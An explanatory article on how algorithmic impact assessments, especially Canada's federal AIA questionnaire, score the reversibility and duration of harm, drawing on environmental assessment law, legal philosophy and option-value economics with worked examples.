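# Irreversibility and Duration of Harm in Algorithmic Impact Scoring

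## What is algorithmic impact scoring, and why does it ask whether harm can be undone?

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of the harm that an automated system could do. The organisation that wants the system usually carries out the review before using it. *Assembling Accountability*, from the research institute Data & Society, describes the work as documenting an undertaking, evaluating the impacts it might cause and settling who is responsible for them. In these assessments, an impact is something an assessor can measure, such as a difference in a hiring program's error rates for men and women, while the harm is that someone is unfairly denied a job.

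Algorithmic impact scoring assigns points to answers about a system and uses them to decide how much scrutiny the system gets. Many schemes include questions about how permanent a harm would be. Reversibility is how fully people can restore the state before the harm, and how much money or effort that takes. Duration is how long the harm lasts, whether or not anyone could undo it. A long harm can still be reversible. For example, if a payment is wrongly refused and nobody corrects the error for six years, the financial loss can still be reversed.

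### A benefit claim as an example

A Canadian federal department might want software that reads each application for a disability benefit and recommends that an official grant or refuse it. The department would have to complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (AIA), an online questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels.

The Institute for the Future of Work's *International learnings on algorithmic impact assessments* records a 2022 event at which Benoit Deshaies, an official at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, explained how to fill in the questionnaire, which the Secretariat oversees. Doing it properly takes developers, any outside supplier, managers of the benefit programme, lawyers, privacy staff and the people who will operate the system. They should do it early in the design, while the answers can still change what the department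 builds. The form then had around 80 questions, including how long the impacts last and how easily someone can reverse them.

The department must publish the result. The accompanying rules cover testing, monitoring, explanation of decisions and review by outside experts, and they impose stricter obligations at higher impact levels. Departments must also give people a way to challenge a decision, so a claimant could ask for a review if the program contributed to a refusal.

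The World Privacy Forum (2024) compared the AIA with tools from the Government of Dubai and a Ghanaian university, and found that all of them produce numerical ratings from self-assessments, so the people who want a system may also be the ones scoring its risk. European data protection law requires a related review, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), for processing of personal data that is likely to be high-risk. Human rights practice contributes the idea of irremediable harm, meaning harm after which nobody can return the victims to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before.

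### How the points work

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, and likelihood is how likely it is to happen. Suppose the benefit program misprints a letter for one claimant in ten and wrongly stops the income of one in a thousand. The misprint is a hundred times as likely but much less severe.

Assessors seldom have good measurements of severity, so they use ordinal scales, which rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. If harm lasting days scores 1, months 2, years 3 and permanent harm 4, the scores mean that permanent harm is worse than harm lasting months, but not that it is twice as bad.

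Adding such numbers produces an additive score, in which a low answer on one factor offsets a high answer on another. Suppose a form has only two questions, one on how many people are affected and one on how hard the harm is to undo, each worth 0 to 4 points. A system that does irreversible harm to a handful of people scores 0 + 4, and one that does fully reversible harm to millions scores 4 + 0, so both receive a total of 4.

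A gate avoids this because a single answer triggers a requirement, whatever the total score. For example, if a human must make the final decision whenever a system scores 4 on reversibility, that safeguard applies to the system that harms a handful of people but not to the one that inconveniences millions.

Every scale also has a top category, and every harm severe enough to reach it gets the same points. If the top category for people affected is "more than 10,000", a system that harms 11,000 people and one that harms 11 million both get 4.

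### Permanence in environmental assessment

US officials had to consider irreversibility decades before anyone proposed scoring algorithms. Data & Society traces environmental impact assessment to the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which required federal officials to prepare a detailed statement on the effects of major federal actions. Under the earlier wording, reproduced in *National Environmental Policy Act* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the statement had to cover "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". It also had to compare short-term uses of the environment with its long-term productivity. The text as amended to 2025, published by the Department of Energy (2025), keeps the clause on irreversible commitments but limits it to "Federal resources". The clause requires officials to disclose these commitments, but not to score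 them.

European law treats reversibility as a property of the impact itself. Annex III of the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive lists the criteria for deciding whether certain kinds of project need a full assessment. A 1997 amendment added these criteria, according to a review of the directive distributed by the IAIA, the international association of impact assessors. The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) included "the duration, frequency and reversibility of the impact" among them. The European Union (2014) changed this to "the expected onset, duration, frequency and reversibility of the impact".

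Annex III has separate lines for probability and for magnitude and spatial extent, which include the size of the population likely to be affected. An assessor who follows the list has to consider how lasting an effect is and how widely it reaches, without a formula for combining the answers.

Canadian federal guidance does offer a formula, though only as one method among several. It comes from the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *Technical Guidance* (2018) on judging whether a project would do significant harm to the environment. The agency told assessors to judge an effect by its magnitude, geographic extent, timing, frequency, duration and reversibility, in the light of its ecological and social context. Likelihood came afterwards, as a separate stage. One worked example concerns a project that would damage fish habitat:

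| Criterion | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological and social context | No known commercial, recreational or Indigenous importance for the species affected | 0 |
| Magnitude and geographic extent | About 25% of important local habitat altered | 5 |
| Timing | Effect reaches sensitive periods such as spawning | 3 |
| Duration | From construction through closure of the project | 2 |
| Frequency | Once | 0 |
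| Reversibility | Reversible after closure | 0 |
| **Total** | | **10** |

An effect becomes significant at 16 points, so this one is not significant. The magnitude scale gives 0 points for altering less than 20% of the important habitat in the local study area, 5 points for 20% to 40%, and 10 points for more than 40%, so altering 41% scores the same as altering all of it. If the project in the table altered all of this habitat and the other answers stayed the same, the total would be 15, which is still not significant under the agency's bands.

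An irreversible effect would raise the total, and the agency said it had given reversibility extra weight. The example shows only the score for a reversible effect, which is 0. For the project in the table, irreversibility would have to add at least six points to change the verdict by itself. Duration adds 2 points because it is rated "long-term", which here means the life of the project.

The agency had doubts about its own calculations. It warned that in most cases, applying a standard ranking system to every part of the environment would neglect the circumstances of each. The same guidance also gave an example of something close to a gate, where one finding could be enough to make an effect significant, with nothing to offset it. An assessor might call the effect on a migratory bird significant if lost or degraded habitat permanently worsened survival or reproduction across the population.

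Canada has since changed its environmental law, and the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Summary of Guidance* (2023) replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a gradient from negligible to high, while keeping duration and reversibility as criteria. The highest column of the agency's table combines "permanent/long term" in one entry, so an effect that lasts several decades can get the same description as one that never ends. An effect may also be low in magnitude, moderate in extent and irreversible. In such cases, the agency asks for a reasonable weighing of the evidence rather than adding up the ratings.

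"Likely" ordinarily means a probability above 50%, but a footnote to that guidance allows assessors to rate an improbable effect as more significant when its consequences would be severe, as in a blowout at an offshore oil well. Environmental assessors therefore already had a reason to make an exception for rare disasters, though the exception is optional. The agency is revising its *Practitioner's Guide to Federal Impact Assessments*, which includes the summary, and cautions that the guide may not match its current practice.

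### From habitats to automated decisions

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed one of the early frameworks for assessing algorithms. They wrote that it drew directly on assessments in environmental protection, data protection, privacy and human rights. They likened it to the American environmental impact statement because both let an agency and the public judge a plan before the agency commits to it.

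Much of what they borrowed was procedure. An agency would disclose a system before acquiring it, assess its likely effects on different communities, take public comments and open the system to outside researchers. People could challenge a poor assessment, in court if necessary, and the agency would repeat its assessment regularly, perhaps every two years. Under this plan, the department with the benefit software would have to defend it in public before signing a contract.

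Canada's own early papers lean more towards scoring, and their origins are harder to trace. In April, the Government of Canada (2018) published a white paper, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada*, which announced a tool for judging how much automation suited a given programme. Officials could then link governance rules to a risk score. Later that year, in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, government lawyer Noel Corriveau described an electronic survey whose answers would raise or lower the assessed risk and yield a level from 1 to 4. Corriveau called scoring the project's greatest challenge. The team had built two scoring systems and considered neither optimal.

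Neither paper names environmental assessment as a model, though Corriveau describes impact assessment in general terms as a way to analyse the possible consequences of an initiative and recommend conditions for it. The five areas the survey was meant to score were socioeconomic impact, effects on government operations, the complexity of the system, data management and procedural fairness. Neither these areas nor the sample questions included duration or reversibility, but by 2022 Deshaies was presenting both as standard parts of the AIA. Another federal agency had published the same two criteria for environmental projects a month before the white paper, so a common origin is plausible, though this is inferred only from the resemblance.

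Christian Sandvig, a scholar of algorithms, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that such proposals "owe a debt to environmental impact assessment", in testimony published by openparliament.ca. Sandvig doubted that the idea would transfer well, because much of the harm that algorithms do may be impossible to foresee. This is a problem for any form that a department completes before using a system, because officials can only rate the permanence of harms that someone has thought of.

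Environmental and algorithmic assessments also cover different subjects. The fish, bird and air-quality examples in the Canadian environmental guidance concern populations and places. A department assessing benefit software considers how a refusal would affect a claimant's income, health or housing. The 2018 white paper mentions a similar range of harms to users, from frustrating service to the mistaken denial of a benefit. It covers only the federal government's own use of AI. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn any task a person can, as "highly theoretical", but acknowledges that such a system would have significant policy implications.

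A scoring scheme built around decisions of that kind may still work for larger harms. The word "irreversible" doesn't specify scale, so an assessor can apply it to an eviction, the collapse of a fishery or a civilizational outcome, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently and drastically reduces what it can achieve. If "irreversible" is the top category, all of these earn the same points for reversibility, and any difference in their scores has to come from other questions on the form. The open question is whether the reversibility and duration criteria, as governments and companies actually score them, measure permanence at every scale or only the permanence of one decision's effect on one person.

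## What makes a harm irreversible, and why should that count for more?

Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that used one or both concepts and found that about three-quarters offered no definition. If an impact questionnaire also leaves "irreversible" undefined, the official who fills it in has to choose among at least four meanings.

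### Four meanings of "reversible"

A harm might count as reversible if an authority can overturn the decision that caused it, someone can restore the victim's earlier state, someone can compensate the victim, or the surrounding society or natural system can recover. These conditions often hold together, and all four do when a benefit office wrongly refuses a claim and corrects itself within a day. But each can also hold alone.

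Suppose a government approves a dam that floods a valley and scatters the people who farmed it, and a court later quashes the approval. The village's graves are still under water, its families have settled in distant towns, and they don't think any sum of money makes up for the loss. *Evaluating irreversible social harms* (Pols and Romijn, 2017) describes a partly similar case, in which foreign biofuel companies acquired land in Tanzania. The companies operated only briefly, but many of the effects on local people showed signs of persisting, even though observers easily assume that life can return to what it was once a company withdraws.

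The power to overturn a decision can also weaken with time. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) discusses a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then a US appeals court judge, about federal projects that go ahead without a proper environmental review. Breyer was worried partly because officials are reluctant to tear down what they have already built. A department that has paid for benefit software and retrained its staff may feel the same reluctance, even if it can legally switch the program off.

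A person's circumstances can be restored even if the decision against them stands. A claimant who misses the deadline for an appeal is stuck with the refusal, but might apply again, succeed, and within a month have the same income and home as before. Nobody compensates them for the month of anxiety, and if the office has treated thousands of people this way, public trust in it may not recover.

People can be compensated for a loss even if what they lost is never restored. Pols and Romijn give the example of a community that trades its formal land rights for a school and a hospital, which the other party builds and maintains. The agreement is final, and the villagers' old way of farming may end for good, but they accept the school and hospital as worth the loss. Pols and Romijn are more critical of a single cash payment, because unless the community invests it in something lasting, the money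 runs out and the loss of land continues.

A society can recover from a harm even when there is no decision to overturn and nobody can restore or compensate the dead. Thirty years after an earthquake kills thousands of people, for example, the city may be richer and more populous than it was before. Recovery need not mean a return to the earlier arrangement. Pols and Romijn hold that a community and the land it depends on can recover by reorganising into a different form that is at least as good for people. Conversely, a village can disappear even if every villager receives fair compensation.

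Whether a harm is reversible also depends on whose resources the assessor considers. Pols and Romijn argue that a change is always reversible or irreversible for a particular party. A week without income may be a nuisance to someone with savings but lead to eviction for someone without them. One harm can therefore make the next less reversible, because a family that has spent its savings on the first error can't afford to recover from the second. Pols and Romijn see one threshold where individuals can no longer repair the damage without the community's help, and another where the community needs help from a national government or an international organisation.

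### How long a harm lasts is a separate question

Duration and reversibility can vary independently, as these cases show:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Brief** | A payment stops on Monday and resumes on Wednesday, with the missing money added | A death on one day |
| **Lasting** | An error sits in a person's file for years until an official corrects it | A species dies out |

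The death belongs in the "brief" row only if the assessor times the event. An assessor who times the loss to the victim and the family would put it in the row below, because that loss has no end. A missed funeral is a clearer example, since the funeral is over in an afternoon and can't be held again. Correcting the file error takes minutes, but if employers turned the person down because of it, the correction doesn't restore the years of work they lost.

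Some definitions of irreversibility include duration. Pols and Romijn follow earlier writers in giving irreversibility three components: the change lasts a long time, undoing it is impossible or very expensive, and it destroys something that is hard to replace. By that standard, a brief harm can't be fully irreversible. The US Supreme Court also combined the two ideas in a 1987 case that Sunstein discusses, describing environmental injury as "often permanent or at least of long duration, i.e., irreparable". A form with separate questions about duration and about reversibility in this sense counts duration twice.

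Climate scientists go further and define irreversibility by time alone. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. In the IPCC's fifth assessment report, a change was irreversible if natural recovery would take much longer than the change itself had taken. The sixth report replaced the duration of the change with "the time scale of interest". If a forest burns in a week and regrows in eighty years, the loss is irreversible under the earlier definition. Under the later one, it is irreversible for someone planning for the next decade but not for someone planning for the next thousand years.

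Both definitions cover natural recovery but not deliberate repair. An online post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, judges reversibility by both how far effects would fade if people stopped sustaining them and how far people could reverse them if they tried. For benefit software, repair matters more than fading, because a wrong entry in a database lasts until someone finds and corrects it.

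The IPCC's wording also helps to explain why "perpetual" means different things for a person and for a society. Someone who loses the use of a hand at 30 may live with the loss for fifty years, which is the rest of their life, so it is fair to call the harm perpetual. A country whose economy is depressed for fifty years suffers badly, but people born afterwards may live as well as if it had never happened. A harm to a society is perpetual only if it lasts for many generations, and so affects people who had no say in the decision that caused it.

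Buhr and colleagues found a similar division in two influential studies of climate tipping points, which separate a "political time horizon" of less than 100 years from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A harm that lasts a whole human life usually fits inside the political horizon. If "perpetual" is the top category on a duration scale and assessors judge duration against the affected person's lifespan, a fifty-year injury can get the same top score as a loss that lasts 10,000 years.

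### Is every harm irreversible?

A simple objection is that nobody can undo anything completely, because time runs one way. Sunstein gives the example of someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working and will never get the afternoon back. If an assessor describes an act precisely enough, including its date, it is irreversible by definition. On this view, an official filling in the questionnaire should give every system the maximum score for irreversibility.

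One can just as easily argue that nothing is irreversible, because people could in principle undo the effects of almost any change with enough time, energy and money. Buhr and colleagues mention de-extinction, the attempt to bring back extinct species, as a sign that irreversibility may depend partly on what people want and can build. Either argument would make an irreversibility score useless, because all systems would get the same one.

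Philosophers have responded by separating different uses of the word. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and considered what each applies to and whether it only describes a change or also evaluates it. The objection from the flow of time resembles the thermodynamic sense. Buhr and colleagues explain that, in this sense, irreversibility is the normal condition of matter and complete reversibility is unattainable in the real world. A doctor who calls kidney damage irreversible means only that the organ won't work properly again. Economists use the word for costs that nobody can recover. By Sunstein's account, buying office computers is partly irreversible for a company because they resell for much less than they cost, while opening a bank account is reversible.

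Most replies to the objection treat irreversibility as a matter of how difficult a harm is to undo, not as a yes-or-no question. The law professor J.B. Ruhl (2007), in *More on Irreversibility and its Importance*, accepted that all systems are irreversible in the strict sense, but argued that the practical issue is how hard it would be to return to roughly the earlier path. Ruhl used the phrase "high-resistance irreversibility" for cases where the effort may exceed what a society can manage or afford. Sunstein likewise suggests a continuum. People can often restore developed land at considerable expense, and can even replant lost forests, but nobody can bring back the 200 people a year that a given level of air pollution might kill. This reply suits scoring schemes because the points on a scale can represent increasing difficulty.

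Cost alone isn't enough, though, because some permanent changes are trivial or even good. In the 2007 piece, Ruhl complained that people treat "irreversible" as if it meant "bad", when the word is neutral about value. Pols and Romijn give education as an example of a beneficial irreversible change. Sunstein's example of a trivial loss is a wisdom tooth, which never grows back, yet nobody proposes special precautions against losing one.

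Sunstein therefore considers the view that irreversibility matters only by making a serious harm count for more. US courts treat it that way when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops someone from acting until the court has decided the case. The plaintiff has to show that the harm would be both irreparable and serious.

If the points for size and permanence are added, the wisdom tooth (0 for size, 4 for permanence) ties with a large but fully reversible disruption (4 for size, 0 for permanence). But if irreversibility amplifies seriousness, the tooth should score close to zero. Multiplying the points would give the tooth a 0, but it would also wrongly give the disruption a 0. And because the points are only ranks, multiplying them is no better justified than adding them.

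Sunstein thinks more than seriousness matters. On one of the "two conceptions" in the title, some losses are different in kind from money. People who mourn an extinct species mean that it was unique and has no real substitute, not just that making up for it would cost a great deal. The species still isn't infinitely valuable, since people will pay only a limited amount to protect it. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) applies a related idea to losses that are "gone forever". In some cases nothing can restore the earlier situation, and in others something can be done, but it isn't enough, or outsiders can never know whether it is.

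Pols and Romijn make a similar point about communities. A new sacred grove may do everything the old one did for the local ecosystem, but the people who worshipped in the old one may still not accept it as a replacement. An official who rates such a loss as reversible because a substitute exists has considered only the grove's function, while the community cares about that particular grove. There is no obvious number for such a loss. Sunstein admits that the conception is hard to put into practice, and he offers it as a way of thinking about certain losses but gives no rule for weighing them.

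### Option value, the economic case for extra weight

The other conception comes from economics and does produce numbers. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher argued that an irreversible choice has a hidden cost when people don't yet know what they would be giving up. Their example, as Sunstein describes it, is a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry reached a related result using the case of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He found that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

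A small calculation shows why. It follows the set-up of *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but uses invented numbers. The owner of a forest can clear it for farming now, or keep it for ten years and then decide again. Farmland is worth 60 in each of the two periods. The forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth 150, if researchers find valuable medicinal plants there, or 10, if they don't. All values are in today's money, and clearing the forest is permanent.

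| Choice now | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Keep it for good | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Keep it, then decide | 20 | 105 | 125 |

An owner who compares only the first two rows will clear the forest, because 120 is more than 100. The third row changes the decision. If the plants turn up, the owner keeps the forest and has 150; otherwise, the owner clears it and has 60. The average is 105, which brings the total value of waiting to 125, or 5 more than clearing now.

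The extra 5 depends on new information arriving. If nobody searches for the plants, an owner who waits will know no more in ten years than today. The best plan after waiting is then to keep the forest for its average value of 80, which brings the total to 100, or 20 less than clearing now. The OECD says more generally that people gain nothing by delay if they can't resolve their ignorance.

The case for waiting also depends on irreversibility. Suppose the owner could clear the forest and later restore it for free. Clearing now would bring 60 in the first period and still leave the choice between 150 and 60 in the second, for a total of 60 + 105 = 165, which is 40 more than waiting. Being unable to undo the choice lowers the value of clearing now by 45, from 165 to 120, and so makes waiting the better choice.

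When restoration is possible but not free, its price determines whether clearing now or waiting is better. If restoring the forest cost 80, an owner who had cleared it and then heard about the plants would have 150 − 80 = 70 from restoring it. Clearing now would be worth 60 plus the average of 70 and 60, which is 125, the same as waiting. At any higher price, waiting is better. Above 90, restoration would leave the owner with less than the 60 from farming, so the harm would be irreversible in the economic sense: the forest would stay cleared even though people knew how to restore it.

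Economists use "quasi-option value" for different amounts in this example. The OECD's definition gives 5, the gain from waiting over the best immediate commitment. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of learning once the owner has decided to wait. That value is 25 here, because waiting is worth 125 to an owner who will learn about the plants and 100 to one who won't. Traeger attributes the first measure to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Both measures lead to the same decision when used correctly.

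Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) turned this reasoning into an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle". When regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. The article's separate principle for catastrophic harm calls for special precautions against worst-case outcomes. Irreversibility and catastrophe are therefore different reasons for caution, and a harm may involve only one of them. Sunstein also uses option value to explain the "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" clause of the US environmental law of 1970, since officials who have to disclose such commitments in advance can still change their minds.

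Running a trial of new benefit software is the counterpart of keeping the forest. A department that doesn't know how often the software will wrongly stop someone's income can run it on a few hundred cases alongside human officials and learn the error rate before anyone loses money. If mistakes were easy to undo, the department could launch the software for everybody and correct them as they appeared. Pols and Romijn likewise recommend that policies in general start as small experiments and expand gradually.

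The extra weight this justifies varies from case to case, and the evidence is thin. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. It also cites Corrigan and colleagues (2008), who asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. The implied cost of giving up the chance to wait a year and learn more was over 75% of what respondents would pay on average. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, found that the theoretical case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

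A scoring form that adds fixed points for "irreversible" harm can reflect this argument only roughly, because the right number of points depends on what people could learn, how soon they could learn it, and how much the choice would limit later options. Two systems with equally permanent effects should get different points if a six-month trial would settle the doubts about one and no trial could settle the doubts about the other.

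### When waiting does the irreversible damage

In the forest example only one choice was irreversible, but often both are. Sunstein objects to treating irreversibility as a general reason for precaution, because precautions have permanent harms of their own. A country that burns less fossil fuel to slow climate change may build more nuclear power stations, which carry irreversible risks. It also can't recover the money it spends on equipment.

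People who accepted the same theory disagreed about climate policy. The judge Richard Posner argued that cutting emissions early preserves the option to slow warming later at lower cost, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long. Others concluded that, under uncertainty, governments should invest less at first because they could never recover the investment. Fisher, who helped found the theory, wrote that in the abstract it didn't clearly favour either side. Sunstein thought the losses from warming were large enough to justify the spending, but he decided this by comparing the likely losses on each side, because irreversibility alone couldn't settle the question.

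Waiting also delays the benefits of acting. Traeger gives the example of a project that costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with even chances. Starting now gains 1 on average. An investor who waits and goes ahead only on good news gains 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, but a period later. Waiting is better only if a gain in the next period is worth more than two-thirds of the same gain today. Someone who needs the money urgently does better to start now, without the information.

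There are also arguments about future people on both sides. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Sunstein quotes, saw little sense in making the present generation pay for the problems of later ones, who will almost certainly be richer. Later generations will probably know more, too. But wealth and knowledge help only with damage that people can still repair, and Sunstein notes that waiting may deprive later decision-makers of much of the flexibility they would need.

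This is awkward for any rule that simply forbids irreversible harm. Pols and Romijn propose something close to such a rule, that governments should never adopt a policy they expect to cause irreversible social harm. But they define harm as wrongful damage to people's interests, so a very strong justification, such as the community's informed consent, can make an irreversible loss permissible. They acknowledge a difficulty with consent, since future members of the community will live with the loss but can't take part in the decision.

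For some years, certain American appeals courts presumed that environmental harm was irreparable and that an injunction should follow. They made an exception when the injunction would itself irreparably harm the environment. Sunstein gives the example of a logging road needed to remove diseased trees. If a court blocks the road to protect the forest, the infection can spread to healthy trees.

Benefit software can present the same choice. Suppose officials decide disability claims by hand, the queue is a year long, and some applicants lose their homes or die while they wait. A program that clears the queue in a month will wrongly refuse some people, and part of that harm will be permanent. Keeping the old process for another year while officials test the program will also do permanent harm, but to different people. If the form covers only the possible effects of using the program, the score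 will leave out the harm to people in the queue.

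## How does Canada's questionnaire turn reversibility and duration into an impact level?

Canada's AIA does cover the people in the queue, but the harm of waiting raises the software's risk score, when one might have expected it to count in the software's favour. Departments have to state what would happen if they didn't use the system. In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for software that sorts old employment insurance claims, the department answered that it couldn't deliver the service in a timely or efficient manner, which added 2 points to the score. Perhaps the form's designers reasoned that a department with no other way to clear its backlog will depend heavily on the software.

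### From answers to an impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete the AIA. The directive took effect in April 2019 and covers systems developed or bought after April 2020. It applies when a department uses a system to make an administrative decision about a client, or an assessment that contributes to one. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sums up an administrative decision as one that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests.

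The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives examples of the decisions covered, such as who gets a benefit, who may enter Canada, whom the public service hires and whether a company may sell a drug. Software that contributes to these decisions needs an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), even if it doesn't use AI or only scores applications or flags unusual ones for an official. Software that never contributes to a decision about a client doesn't need an AIA, however much harm it could do.

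The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a web page dated May 2026, explains the current calculation. A department with new benefit software would answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or how it is managing that risk. Some answers are written explanations and others carry points. In the Government of Canada's published source code for a prototype of the questionnaire, each answer's label includes its points, so "item1-3" is the first answer on a list and scores 3.

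The tool adds the points for the risk answers to get the raw impact score, which can't exceed 169. It adds the mitigation points separately, up to a maximum of 77. The tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score only if the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes at least 62 points.

The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level:

| Impact level | Official description | Percentage | Points |
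|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact | 0–25% | 0–43 |
| II | Moderate impact | 26–50% | 44–85 |
| III | High impact | 51–75% | 86–127 |
| IV | Very high impact | 76–100% | 128–169 |

The last column assumes that the tool rounds to the nearest whole percentage, because the official bands leave small gaps between them.

A system with a raw impact score of 145 is at 86%, which is Level IV. If the department qualifies for the deduction, the score falls to 123.25, or 73%, which is Level III. Any raw score from 128 to 150 drops a level in this way. In this example the deduction removes almost 22 points, and it reduces the points for permanent harm along with all the others. This makes some sense because testing and audits can make errors rarer, but an audit trail doesn't make an error easier to undo.

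Each level comes with required safeguards, but adopting them doesn't lower the level, which only a new AIA can do. Departments complete the form a second time before launch, then must review it on a schedule and whenever they change what the system does. The Government of Canada estimated that version 0.10.0, an earlier edition of the form, took at least 35 minutes to complete.

### The two questions

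The questions on reversibility and duration are both in the part of the form about impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the revised wording, and the 2026 web page describes a form with the same thirteen sections. A department answers "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?" and "How long could impacts from the decision last?" by choosing from these options:

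| Reversibility | Duration | Points for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Impacts are most likely to be brief | 1 |
| Likely reversible | Some impacts may last a matter of months, but some lingering impacts may last longer | 2 (assumed for reversibility) |
| Difficult to reverse | Impacts can last years | 3 (assumed) |
| Irreversible | Most impacts are perpetual | 4 (assumed) |

The known point values come from assessments that departments made with version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire. Employment and Social Development Canada received 1 point for "Reversible" and 1 for "brief", and other assessments show 2 for "a matter of months". These values suggest a scale from 1 to 4, but it is unconfirmed for the higher answers and for the current version.

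The impact area's total of 52 points is at least consistent with a maximum of 4 points each for the reversibility and duration questions. Six other questions in the area also have four answers, running from "Little to no impact" to "Very high impact". If all eight questions have a maximum of 4, they account for 32 points and leave 20 for the rest of the area.

The form doesn't define "reversible", so officials have to decide what it means. On its 2026 web page, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat adds to the confusion by referring in one passage to the "reversibility and duration of the decision" and in another to the duration and reversibility of its potential impacts on clients. If a tribunal overturns the refusal of a disability benefit after the claimant has lost a home, the decision was reversible, but the loss of the home, one of its main impacts, may not have been. The question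 on the form is about impacts, so the official should consider that loss, but someone who had just read the first passage might consider only the appeal.

An appeals process can also count twice. In version 0.10.0, a process for challenging decisions earned 2 mitigation points, and letting staff override the system earned 2 more. A department could choose "Reversible" because clients can appeal, and then collect mitigation points for the same process.

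A different problem with the duration answers is that they don't form a single scale. The lowest answer is about what is most likely, the middle two about what may or can happen, and the highest about what happens in most cases. Suppose the benefit software wrongly stops the income of one claimant in a thousand, and a few of these people never recover. The impacts are most likely to be brief, and they can also last years, but most of them aren't perpetual. An official who reads the answers literally can therefore never choose the top one for a system whose permanent harms are rare, no matter how bad those harms are.

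The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's wiki page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, lists a guide to the AIA written to make answers more consistent. The safeguards that follow from the score were also unclear. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, said that people putting it into practice looked for the standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one.

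### How much the two answers are worth

The maximum score for each part of the form limits how much any one question can affect the overall score. The earlier figures below come from an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, published when the form had 51 risk questions.

| Risk area | Earlier maximum | 2026 maximum | Share of 2026 total |
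|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 0 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 6 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 7 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 42 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 44 | 55 | 33% |
| **Total** | **126** | **169** | |

A system that earned every available point for impact and none in any other area would have 52 points out of 169, or 31%, which would put it in Level II, "moderate impact". Reversibility and duration therefore couldn't raise a system above Level II without points from other areas, even if they accounted for every impact point.

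If the reversibility and duration questions are worth at most 4 points each, together they supply up to 8 of the 169 possible points, or 4.7%. On the earlier form, 8 points would have been 6.3% of the total, so these questions have probably lost some of their weight as the form has grown. The mildest answers already earn 1 point each, so changing both answers from mildest to most severe adds 6 points, or 3.6% of the total.

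In version 0.10.0, a department got 4 points for connecting a system to other IT systems and another 4 for using data from several sources. Together, these routine features of government software added as many points as answering "Irreversible" and "perpetual" would have. They arguably deserve some weight, because a wrong entry can spread through linked databases before anyone notices it. But it is harder to justify giving the data area as a whole a higher maximum than the impact area.

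The impact level is therefore a poor indicator of how permanent the harm is. A system whose impacts the department rated "Reversible" and "brief" would still reach Level IV, with 163 points, or 96%, if it had the maximum score on every other question. Another could do irreversible and perpetual harm and stay in Level I, as long as the rest of the form added no more than 35 points.

The two questions can still decide the level when a system is close to a boundary. The employment insurance software had a raw impact score of 30 out of 126, or 24%, which put it in Level I. Data questions accounted for 18 of the 30 points. Under the assumed scale, the most severe answers on reversibility and duration would have added 6 points, raising the score to 36, or 29%. That would have put the software in Level II, for which the directive required an expert review. On the current form, each band is about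 42 points wide, so adding 6 points changes the level only for a system within 6 points of the next band.

The form adds up its points, so a permanent misspelling in a file that nobody reads gets as many points for permanence as a permanent loss of income. The score therefore can't reflect Sunstein's idea that irreversibility should make a serious harm count for more.

The number of people affected doesn't add to the score. Departments state what proportion of their clients the system will cover, so a programme that uses it for all 200 of its clients gives the same answer as one that uses it for all two million. The Secretariat does suggest reviewing an AIA more often if a system affects many people.

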